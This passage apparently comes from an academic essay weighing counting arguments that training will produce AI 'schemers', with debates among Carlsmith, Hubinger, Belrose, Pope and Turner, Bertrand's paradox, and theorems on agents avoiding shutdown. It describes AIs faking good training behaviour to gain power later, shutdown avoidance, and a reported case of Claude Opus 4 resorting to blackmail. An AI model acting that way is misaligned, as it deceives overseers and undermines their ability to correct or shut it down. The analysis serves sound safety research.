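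Sen Sharma and colleagues found evidence that the model repeatedly rereads the task list and compares it with the code so far, rather than filling this apparent goal slot once and keeping its contents. When they changed what a larger set of 250 heads read from the list, the model switched to the substituted task about 94% of the time. They note that this process counts as having a goal on some philosophical accounts, but not on those that require a single lasting representation. The tasks were short and spelled out in the prompt, so we can't tell from this experiment whether training leaves a similar slot for final goals in the parameters.

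*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that a language model moving through a grid encodes a rough map that includes its own position and its goal's, and that its actions are broadly consistent with this map.

Hägele and colleagues measured how consistent a model's errors are when it attempts the same task many times. In tests of models from 2025, the errors became less consistent the longer the models reasoned or acted. The researchers also trained transformers to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the transformers got larger, their average endpoint improved faster than their consistency. A network may therefore learn a goal before it can pursue it reliably, and some of its failures may not serve any goal.

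If goal realism is right, we can count the possible contents of the slot separately from the rest of the network. There could be 2^80,000 of them or more, and the size limit would hardly matter. If reductionism is right, we have to count policies, and the number of goals depends on how finely we label those policies. In the example with 1,000 situations, the 2^625 goal-directed policies had only four goals among them because we named each goal after its outcome. The evidence so far supports something like a slot for instructions, but doesn't settle whether networks also have a slot for their own goals.

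### Whether human values could be too complex

Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values. If human values were too complex for any feasible network, the size limit would exclude the goals people most want an AI to have.

Human values might be too complex to fit in a network. Whether a lie is acceptable can depend on who hears it, what it is meant to achieve and what the people involved have agreed to, and each additional yes-or-no detail doubles the number of possible cases. Fifty details give 2^50 cases, and the trillion-parameter network could not store an arbitrary verdict for every one. People's values also differ. If each of eight billion people had values that took 80,000 bits to describe and had nothing in common with anyone else's, describing them all would take 6.4 × 10^14 bits, 40 times what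 the network can hold.

But human verdicts come from finite brains. By Häggström's figures, a brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 synapses, the connections between them. If each synapse stored a 16-bit number, a brain would hold 1.6 × 10^15 bits. A table of verdicts on cases with 60 details would take over 700 times as many bits, so nobody's judgments can be that arbitrary. The brain's total is still 100 times what the trillion-parameter network holds, but it has to cover all of a person's knowledge and skills as well as their values.

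Armstrong argues that an AI could have any goal a human has ever had, since a sufficiently detailed digital copy of that person would have that goal. This shows that some machine could hold human values, though it might need to be larger than today's networks.

Carlsmith uses language models, which already seem to represent concepts such as honesty, to estimate how much space a concept needs. If a trillion-parameter model uses at most 1% of its parameters to represent at least 10,000 concepts of this complexity, each takes at most about a million parameters on average. A thousand such concepts would then take up at most about 0.1% of the network. A goal that refers to concepts the network already represents needs little extra space.

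Using a word correctly in conversation is easier than judging unfamiliar cases as people would, and nobody knows how many more parameters the harder task takes. The values that people can explain and apply probably fit easily in a network, but an exact record of everyone's verdicts on every case might not fit. A network could instead store a short reference such as "what these people would approve of if they understood the consequences." Those people would then determine the verdicts, and the network would only need to predict or request them.

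## Arguments from the number of possible goals

The goal-counting argument predicts that training will probably give an AI system a goal that its developers would not accept. It has three premises:

1. Many different goals would lead a system to perform well in training.
2. Only a small share of those goals are acceptable.
3. Training picks among those goals roughly in proportion to their number, or to some other measure of how common they are.

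We can write the conclusion as odds. Suppose that U unacceptable goals and A acceptable ones would all lead to good performance, and that training is r times as likely to produce a typical unacceptable goal as a typical acceptable one. The odds of an unacceptable goal are then

(U / A) × r.

Let r be the average probability of an unacceptable goal divided by the average probability of an acceptable one. If there are a million unacceptable goals for each acceptable one and r is 1, the odds are a million to one in favor of an unacceptable goal. If r is one in a billion, the odds are a thousand to one in favor of an acceptable goal. Counting goals gives only the ratio of unacceptable to acceptable goals, so most of the dispute is about r. Mingard and colleagues found that functions fitting the same training set can differ in probability by hundreds of orders of magnitude, so r could be extremely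 large or extremely small.

### Versions of the argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an informal version on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On a page about unintended goals, they imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might end up wanting to move its arm smoothly, get approving looks or see bright colors, and most likely it would want a mixture of such things. All of these drives lead to a red barn in training, but a much smarter AI in a different environment could act on them in very different ways. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, they expect such an AI to pursue something that looks pointless to people and to cause human extinction as a side effect.

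Yudkowsky and Soares's main evidence is human evolution, which selected for reproduction but did not make people want as many children as possible. They ran an online poll that offered to put one of the respondent's chromosomes into each of a million children for $1. A child gets 23 chromosomes from each parent, so genetically the offer was worth about 43,000 ordinary children. (They divide by 46 and get 21,739.) Of more than 1,500 respondents, 49% declined. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll too seriously, partly because the offer came from a "shady superbeing".

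Evolution shows that a selection process can produce goals that differ from what it selects for, but it less clearly supports an argument from the number of possible goals. People like food, sex and approval, which helped their ancestors reproduce, and these are a tiny and fairly predictable part of all the things an animal could want.

Good behavior is also weak evidence of good goals, because an AI with stranger drives might behave just as well under ordinary conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* and suggest looking at unusual cases instead, such as those in which the model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail. The philosopher David Thorstad gives ordinary behavior more weight. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he describes asking the chatbot GPT-4o whether it would give everyone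 tumors to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that it can represent the relevant concepts, but an AI that only wanted to look good would have given the same answer.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith discusses a more careful version of the argument. It concerns schemers, meaning AIs that perform well in training as a way to gain power later. Suppose training rewards an AI for collecting gold coins during an episode, which is a limited stretch of activity. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of AI that would get a high reward:

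| What the AI wants | Why it collects coins |
|---|---|
| gold coins during the episode | this is its goal |
| something closely tied to coins, such as round gold things | the coins are round and gold |
| the reward itself | coins bring reward |
| almost anything in the long term, such as paperclips | good performance helps it gain power later |

The goals in the first three rows have to be quite specific, while a schemer could want paperclips, staples, happiness or countless other things. So among the possible models that get a high reward, more are schemers than non-schemers, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument.

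The hazy counting argument has a weaker conclusion. There seem to be lots of ways for an AI to end up a schemer and still get a high reward, so without a good reason to think training avoids them, we should take the possibility seriously. Carlsmith finds this version more persuasive, though "unprincipled and informal". He estimates the probability of scheming at about 25% if the AI has goals and understands its situation. The number of goals still matters here. Carlsmith gives much less weight to the possibility that an AI plays along in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get raises, since so few goals lead to it.

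Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, made a similar argument in a 2022 talk, using characters from Christianity. Christ wants what God wants, Martin Luther tries to do what the Bible says, and Blaise Pascal behaves well to get into heaven. According to Hubinger, there is essentially only one possible Christ. There are more possible Luthers, because a mind can refer to the Bible in several ways, and far more possible Pascals, because people with almost any goal would prefer heaven to hell.

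### Carlsmith's reservations

Carlsmith explains that the simplest counting arguments fail because they ignore how strongly a process can select. For example, most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but engineers still build cars. The strict version accounts for some selection by counting only AIs that get a high reward, but it assumes that training is equally likely to pick any of them.

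Carlsmith compares this to guessing where Bob had dinner. Even if there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may have gone to a Mexican restaurant because he prefers the food. If we do not know what he likes, we might spread our guesses over types of food instead of over restaurants. Similarly, training might favor non-schemers as a group, however few of them there are.

Training might easily overcome even an enormous majority of schemers. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each training step can at least halve the number of remaining goals. Then 100 steps are enough, and a large training run may have more than a million. However, a step can favor non-schemers only if something about them is better for training. A schemer that gives the same answers as a non-schemer gets the same reward, so the answers alone cannot produce those halvings.

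One possible source is the extra computation that scheming requires. Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that can perform fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence. If a schemer needs ten of those steps to work out that it should play along, it loses at least 0.1% of the computation it could have used to get a higher reward. A simpler goal might save it a millionth of the network's parameters, or 0.0001%, so on this rough calculation the loss is a thousand times larger than the saving. Carlsmith warns that this may not apply to real networks, for example because they can do some of the extra reasoning in parallel. But the calculation suggests how a network's limited size could make schemers less likely without making any of them impossible.

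### What the size limit does to the premises

Fixing the network's size makes the count easier to define. As Carlsmith notes, the space of possible goals is vague and seems infinite, so saying that there are "more" goals of one kind than another requires some measure of size. Such a network on a real computer has a finite number of parameter settings, which we could in principle count.

The limit also leaves many goals that are compatible with good training performance. The previous section described 2^80,000 possible goals, each of which assigns an 8-bit weight to each of 10,000 features. If scheming works, nearly all of these goals could lead to good performance.

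How many of these goals are acceptable depends mostly on how closely a goal must match what people want. Thorstad points out that an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but hardly dangerous. If each of the 10,000 weights can be up to eight steps too high or too low, about 17 of its 256 values are acceptable. There are then 17^10,000, or about 2^40,875, acceptable goals instead of one, but they are still only about one in 2^39,125 of all possible goals. If only 20 of the features matter, the acceptable share rises to about one in 2^78. The size limit doesn't affect these shares, because the network can store acceptable and unacceptable goals equally well.

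The limit on what a fixed-size network can express rules out the assumption that training draws uniformly from all functions, because such a draw would almost certainly pick one the network cannot compute. Few people, if any, seem to have made this assumption.

- Carlsmith describes a uniform draw over individual models, not all functions, and explains why it may be a bad approximation.
- Hubinger says that counting functions is never sound and that he did not intend to do so.
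- Ryan Greenblatt doubts that any serious argument assumed it, because earlier writers discussed goals in terms of "bits" and "complexity".

Gyges offers the best evidence on the other side, a passage on the orthogonality thesis. According to the passage, a superintelligence with a "randomly generated utility function" (a random assignment of scores to outcomes) would do nothing worthwhile. Gyges considers this conclusive, but the passage describes what would happen if someone generated a goal at random. It doesn't state that training does this or specify the distribution. Gyges also quotes a claim that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, however people train it, and argues that this makes sense only as a comparison of sizes. The claim could equally be a summary of several other reasons for pessimism.

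The experiments with seven input bits are an objection to assuming a uniform draw over the functions that the network can express, because random parameters produced some functions vastly more often than others. The size limit is not an objection to that assumption.

### The principle of indifference

The principle of indifference is the rule that we should give possibilities equal probability when we have no evidence favoring one over another. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope argue that counting arguments depend on this principle and that the principle is false.

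The standard objection is a puzzle by the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and then draw a random chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? The answer depends on what we choose at random:

| What we choose uniformly | When the chord is longer than a side | Probability |
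|---|---|---|
| the two endpoints | with one endpoint at a corner, the other lies between the opposite corners | 1/3 |
| a point on a radius, through which the chord passes at a right angle | the point is in the inner half of the radius | 1/2 |
| the chord's midpoint, anywhere inside the circle | the midpoint lies in a central circle with a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

Each method treats something as equally likely, but they disagree because the question does not say how anyone draws the chord.

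The same thing happens with neural networks. For the threshold neuron with 36 settings, "always 0" had a probability of 1/4 if we counted the functions that fit and 12/15 if we counted the settings that fit.

Belrose and Pope add that the principle of indifference works for coins and dice because people make them to land on each side equally often. But it gives the wrong answer if we apply it to a die's orientation in space, since dice almost never come to rest on a corner. And if we divide the future into "it happens" and "it doesn't", the principle gives every event a probability of 50%.

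Carlsmith replied that if we know only that one of a town's 1,000 people is a murderer, it seems reasonable to think that any particular resident is probably innocent, even though nobody designed murderers to be evenly distributed. He argued that Belrose and Pope, who reject the principle of indifference, do not explain why spreading our guesses evenly is sensible in this case but not for an AI's goals.

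The critics' second argument is a parody about four-digit addition, in which the same reasoning leads to the false prediction that neural networks fail on new inputs. Carlsmith answered with another story about Bob, whose city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, along with 1,000 movie theaters, 100 golf courses and one escape room. Bob went golfing last week, so a guess based on numbers, that he went to the movies, would have been wrong. Carlsmith doubts that this should much change our guess about where Bob eats dinner.

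The answer depends on how closely the two choices are related. We can learn little about food from golf, but the same training process determines both how a network generalizes and what goals it has. The success of neural networks on new inputs is therefore good evidence that r can be very small for functions that fail on ordinary inputs, but weaker evidence about schemers, which also do well on ordinary inputs. Carlsmith accepts that evidence about what training favors could quickly outweigh a count, and wants to see what that evidence implies for schemers in particular.

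Some philosophers try to save the principle by restricting it. Michael Huemer, for example, proposes applying it only to the most basic quantities in an explanation. Belrose and Pope discuss his proposal and deny that goals are basic in this sense. A neural network's parameters are a better candidate, because they determine its behavior. But we don't need the principle for the starting parameters, since programmers choose the distribution from which the computer draws them, much as one could specify how to draw Bertrand's chord. Working out which goals result is much harder than choosing that distribution.

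### Counting functions, algorithms or parameters

Hubinger replied to Belrose and Pope that their parody counts the wrong things. He illustrated the mistake with a flawed argument that a learner given data points on a straight line should memorize them, because there is only one way to continue the line but many ways to memorize the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere. According to Hubinger, the error is the claim that there is only one way to continue the line. Many programs compute the same line, and one can always add comments or other unused text to the shortest of them.

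Another commenter explained this with a one-megabyte program file, which contains 8 million bits. Suppose that memorizing the examples takes half of them and a general rule takes 2,400. The unused bits can have any value:

| Program | Bits it needs | Bits left over | Number of files |
|---|---|---|---|
| memorizes the examples | 4,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 2^4,000,000 |
| applies the rule | 2,400 | 7,997,600 | 2^7,997,600 |

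There are 2^3,997,600 times as many files that implement the rule as files that memorize the examples, even though memorizing allows far more functions. Counting programs therefore leads us to expect that learners generalize, provided the rule is shorter than the list of examples. Hubinger concluded that we can't infer anything about counts over algorithms from the failure of a count over functions.

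Belrose objected that training a neural network adjusts the parameters of one arithmetic circuit, whose structure, size and running time stay the same, rather than searching through programs or circuits of varying lengths. Belrose therefore thought that three common models of learning did not apply: the universal prior, speed priors (which favor programs that run quickly) and circuit priors (which favor functions with small circuits).

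Hubinger replied that restricting the formalism to algorithms of a fixed size is trivial, and that he usually does so. Belrose asked how one could still favor smaller programs or circuits if all of them were the same size.

Hubinger is right on this point, since the program files in the table all have the same size and simple rules still have more files than complex ones. Shannon's proof treats circuits the same way, padding a small circuit with gates that copy its output. A function with a small circuit then has more descriptions of the full size than a function that needs every gate. But this doesn't answer Belrose's main objection that a real network's parameters may not behave like the bits of a program file. In the experiments with small networks, the preference for simple functions depended on the architecture and the starting weights.

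Belrose and Hubinger also disagreed about what an algorithm is. Belrose attributed three assumptions to Hubinger's approach and rejected them all: that there is a fact about which algorithm a network implements, that this algorithm is something like a program or a Boolean circuit, and that we can count such algorithms separately from the network and its function. Belrose thought the goal-counting argument is most naturally read as counting functions, grouped by the goal they correspond to, and that counting programs or circuits makes for an even weaker argument.

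Hubinger and Belrose came closest to agreeing about parameters. Hubinger said he would be happy to count parameter settings, but that nobody understands them well enough to do it effectively. Belrose accepted using the actual distribution of starting parameters, but wouldn't call this a counting argument, because it does not assume that unknown possibilities are equally likely. Belrose also suggested using a Gaussian process, a mathematical description of what very wide networks with random parameters compute. Hubinger welcomed the idea but said it would be hard to get from such low-level properties to a conclusion about deception. Nobody in the exchange produced such a calculation.

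Alex Turner, another AI researcher, also thought that counting functions was a mistake. Turner argued that predicting scheming requires knowing what volume of the space of parameter settings leads to it, including all the settings that compute the same function. Turner doubted that Hubinger had been counting parameter settings all along. In the talk, Hubinger allowed for only one Christ, but reordering a network's neurons gives many settings with the same behavior. Hubinger replied that the talk was meant to convey the argument at a very high level.

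Turner concluded that counting arguments provide almost no evidence that language models will become schemers after ordinary training on text and light training on human feedback. Turner explicitly set aside AIs that developers deliberately train to act autonomously.

Hubinger had once hoped that a circuit prior might rule out deception, because a deceptive system needs extra gates to work out when to deceive. By the time of the exchange, he considered circuit priors useful but thought that even a preference for small circuits would not prevent deception. Belrose thought he was very likely wrong about this, despite considering circuit priors irrelevant to neural networks. Neither gave a proof, and Hubinger said that he now expected more from experiments than from theory.

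### Counting and simplicity

In the comments on the same essay, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that the counting argument and the simplicity argument are "two sides of the same coin." The simplicity argument is that schemers can have simpler goals than non-schemers, so a process that favors simplicity will favor schemers.

Suppose an AI's planner reads its goal from a 57-bit slot, enough to choose three concepts from a million, and one setting of the slot means "be helpful". The counting argument is that this setting is one of 2^57. The simplicity argument is that describing the planner with the helpful goal takes 57 more bits than describing it with the slot unspecified. If we fill the unspecified slot with random bits, both arguments give the helpful goal a probability of 2^(−57).

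This works only if the contents of the slot don't affect performance in training. Byrnes thinks they wouldn't for a sufficiently capable AI, because whatever it wanted, its best strategy would be to give the right answers and wait. A less capable AI with the wrong goal would fail in training, so training would change the slot's contents. Byrnes accepts that counting provides negligible evidence of doom if scheming is unrealistic for other reasons.

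Byrnes also acknowledges that long-term planning and deception are rare among possible networks, so a count gives some reason to expect that a network will lack these abilities. But he argues that if we are discussing a powerful AI, we have already assumed that training produced them, and the remaining question is which goals they serve.

Another commenter asked what the counting contributes once some goals are much more probable than others. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that the chance of heads is close to 60%. One reply was that we can multiply the number of goals of each kind by their probability. That is correct, and it is the formula with r again, but the argument then depends on the probabilities as much as on the number of goals.

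Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument. In their parody, a preference for simplicity should favor memorization, because a network that memorizes its training examples could do something very simple everywhere else, such as always giving the same answer. This is weaker than their parody of the counting argument, because the network must also store the examples. In the addition example, a lookup table took 81,345 parameters, while a network that adds correctly needed 80.

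One commenter brought up an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an AI on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to run to the right and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. When they placed the coin at random in just a couple of percent of the training episodes, the AI learned to go for the coin, even though an astronomical number of strange strategies would still have fit those episodes.

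Thorstad cites a similar case of an AI that was supposed to open chests but learned to collect keys for their own sake. "Run to the right" and "collect keys" are both simple rules that happened to work in training, whereas a goal drawn at random would probably have nothing to do with the game. These failures therefore support the narrower worry that the simplest goal that fits the training might not be the one developers want. More varied training could plausibly correct goals like these, but it would not help against a capable schemer, which would perform well in the new situations too.

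### Drawing weights at random

In May 2026 a post on the forum LessWrong used Bertrand's paradox to argue that counting arguments make people overconfident about AI. The number of bad goals depends on how we describe the possibilities, much as Greenland's size on a map depends on the projection. The author argued that people should instead study how training selects among goals.

The commenter williawa objected that friendly goals make up a tiny share of the possibilities under almost any reasonable description of them. To avoid the paradox, williawa proposed drawing AIs at random by filling in the weights of a transformer with 10^15 layers and 10^17 numbers passing from each layer to the next, using a fixed number format. Williawa argued that a few of the possible settings would give a superintelligent AI, and that only a vanishing fraction of those AIs would be friendly. Making friendly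 ones likely would, on this argument, require putting a lot of very specific information into the distribution.

With the usual design, this transformer would have about 1.2 × 10^50 parameters, roughly one for every atom in the Earth. At 16 bits per parameter, it could not express every function of 171 input bits. Williawa's argument already accounts for this limit, because a draw over weight settings can only produce functions that the network can express, so the limit is not an objection to it.

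The author agreed that this was a more reasonable starting point, but answered with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would produce one with legs, and most might produce blobs of brain tissue. Yet evolution produced many intelligent animals with legs, because legs are useful. We don't know how hard it is to design a training process that makes friendliness similarly common.

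williawa then gave some invented numbers to show how the argument was supposed to work. The chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly might be one in 10^9999. Starting from a model that has learned from human text might raise it to about 20%, and further training to about 50%. williawa concluded that counting tells us something, but that almost all the work lies in estimating what training changes. With these numbers, it is hard to see what the count contributes. If training can raise the chance from one in 10^9999 to 50%, someone who started from one in a million or one in 10^50,000 would still have to study the training to reach an answer.

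The best point in favor of counting arguments is that the information needed to pick out a particular goal must have a source. A random network is not friendly, so anyone who expects a friendly AI should be able to say what in its training would make it friendly.

Gyges answers that training uses large amounts of human writing and builds on existing systems, so developers search near things they already have. Gyges compares the goal-counting argument to the creationist argument that working proteins are too rare for evolution to have found them. The creationist argument doesn't account for natural selection working step by step, or for new proteins often resembling old ones. For example, the proteins that detect red and green light in the human eye are about 96% alike.

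Gyges also compares the argument to a misuse of the "no free lunch" theorems. These theorems show that all optimization methods do equally well on average over all possible problems, so optimization would look hopeless if real problems were a random sample. Shannon's count gives a similar reason to distrust such averages, because almost all functions are ones nobody could compute or would want to.

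The comparison with creationism works against the claim that training draws minds at random, but less well against the argument about schemers. Natural selection finds working proteins because a protein that fails harms the organism. Training finds good behavior for a similar reason, but if a schemer and an honest AI behave identically in training, their behavior can't lead training to favor the honest one. Human text could still make honesty more likely from the start, which would be a reason to expect a small r, but Gyges does not show that it makes r small enough.

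### Counting reward functions

Some researchers have proved theorems about what "most" goals would lead an AI to do. Thorstad examines a 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues about agents that move between states and receive a reward in each. Such an agent usually does better by keeping its options open. Since shutting down leaves no options, agents with most reward functions would avoid shutting down.

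"Most" refers to rearrangements of the rewards. Suppose a very patient agent can either shut down or enter a room with two states and stay in either one forever. It will choose whichever of the three states has the highest reward. If the rewards are all different, we can assign them to the states in six ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only two. So the agent avoids shutdown in two thirds of the arrangements.

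Thorstad objects that redescribing shutdown can reverse this result. Suppose the single shutdown state is replaced with a large network of harmless states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland, where the agent can move around but can never leave or do anything except count sheep. If Dreamland has 98 states and the room still has two, 98% of the arrangements now make the agent enter Dreamland. Trusting the count would then mean that we can make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland. But if we think a sensible agent would regard all those states as much the same as being shut down, the number of states is not a good guide to what it would do. This is much like Bertrand's paradox, with states in place of chords.

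Thorstad also argues that we learn little about any particular agent by rearranging rewards, since an agent acts on the rewards it has. An agent that gives shutdown a value of 3 and every other state at most 2 will shut down, no matter how many rearrangements would have made it do something else. When we don't know in advance which rewards an AI will end up with, the number of rearrangements helps us predict its behavior only if training is about equally likely to produce each of them, which the theorem does not show. Turner later described this paper and a follow-up as "irrelevant counting arguments".

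Even if power is useful for most goals, an AI might not seek it by any means available. Thorstad notes that money would help with many of a person's goals, but most people would not rob a bank for it, because they also care about other things. Anyone predicting a catastrophe has to show that the AI's other goals would not restrain it in the same way.

The size limit can matter for theorems of this kind. Suppose there are 2^50 states and the agent values exactly half of them. There are then nearly 2^(2^50) ways to rearrange the rewards, and the trillion-parameter network can store fewer than one in 2^(10^15) of them. A claim that is true of most rearrangements could therefore be false of every one the network can store. But if the agent values only one state, there are just 2^50 rearrangements, and the network can store any of them because each takes only 50 bits to specify.
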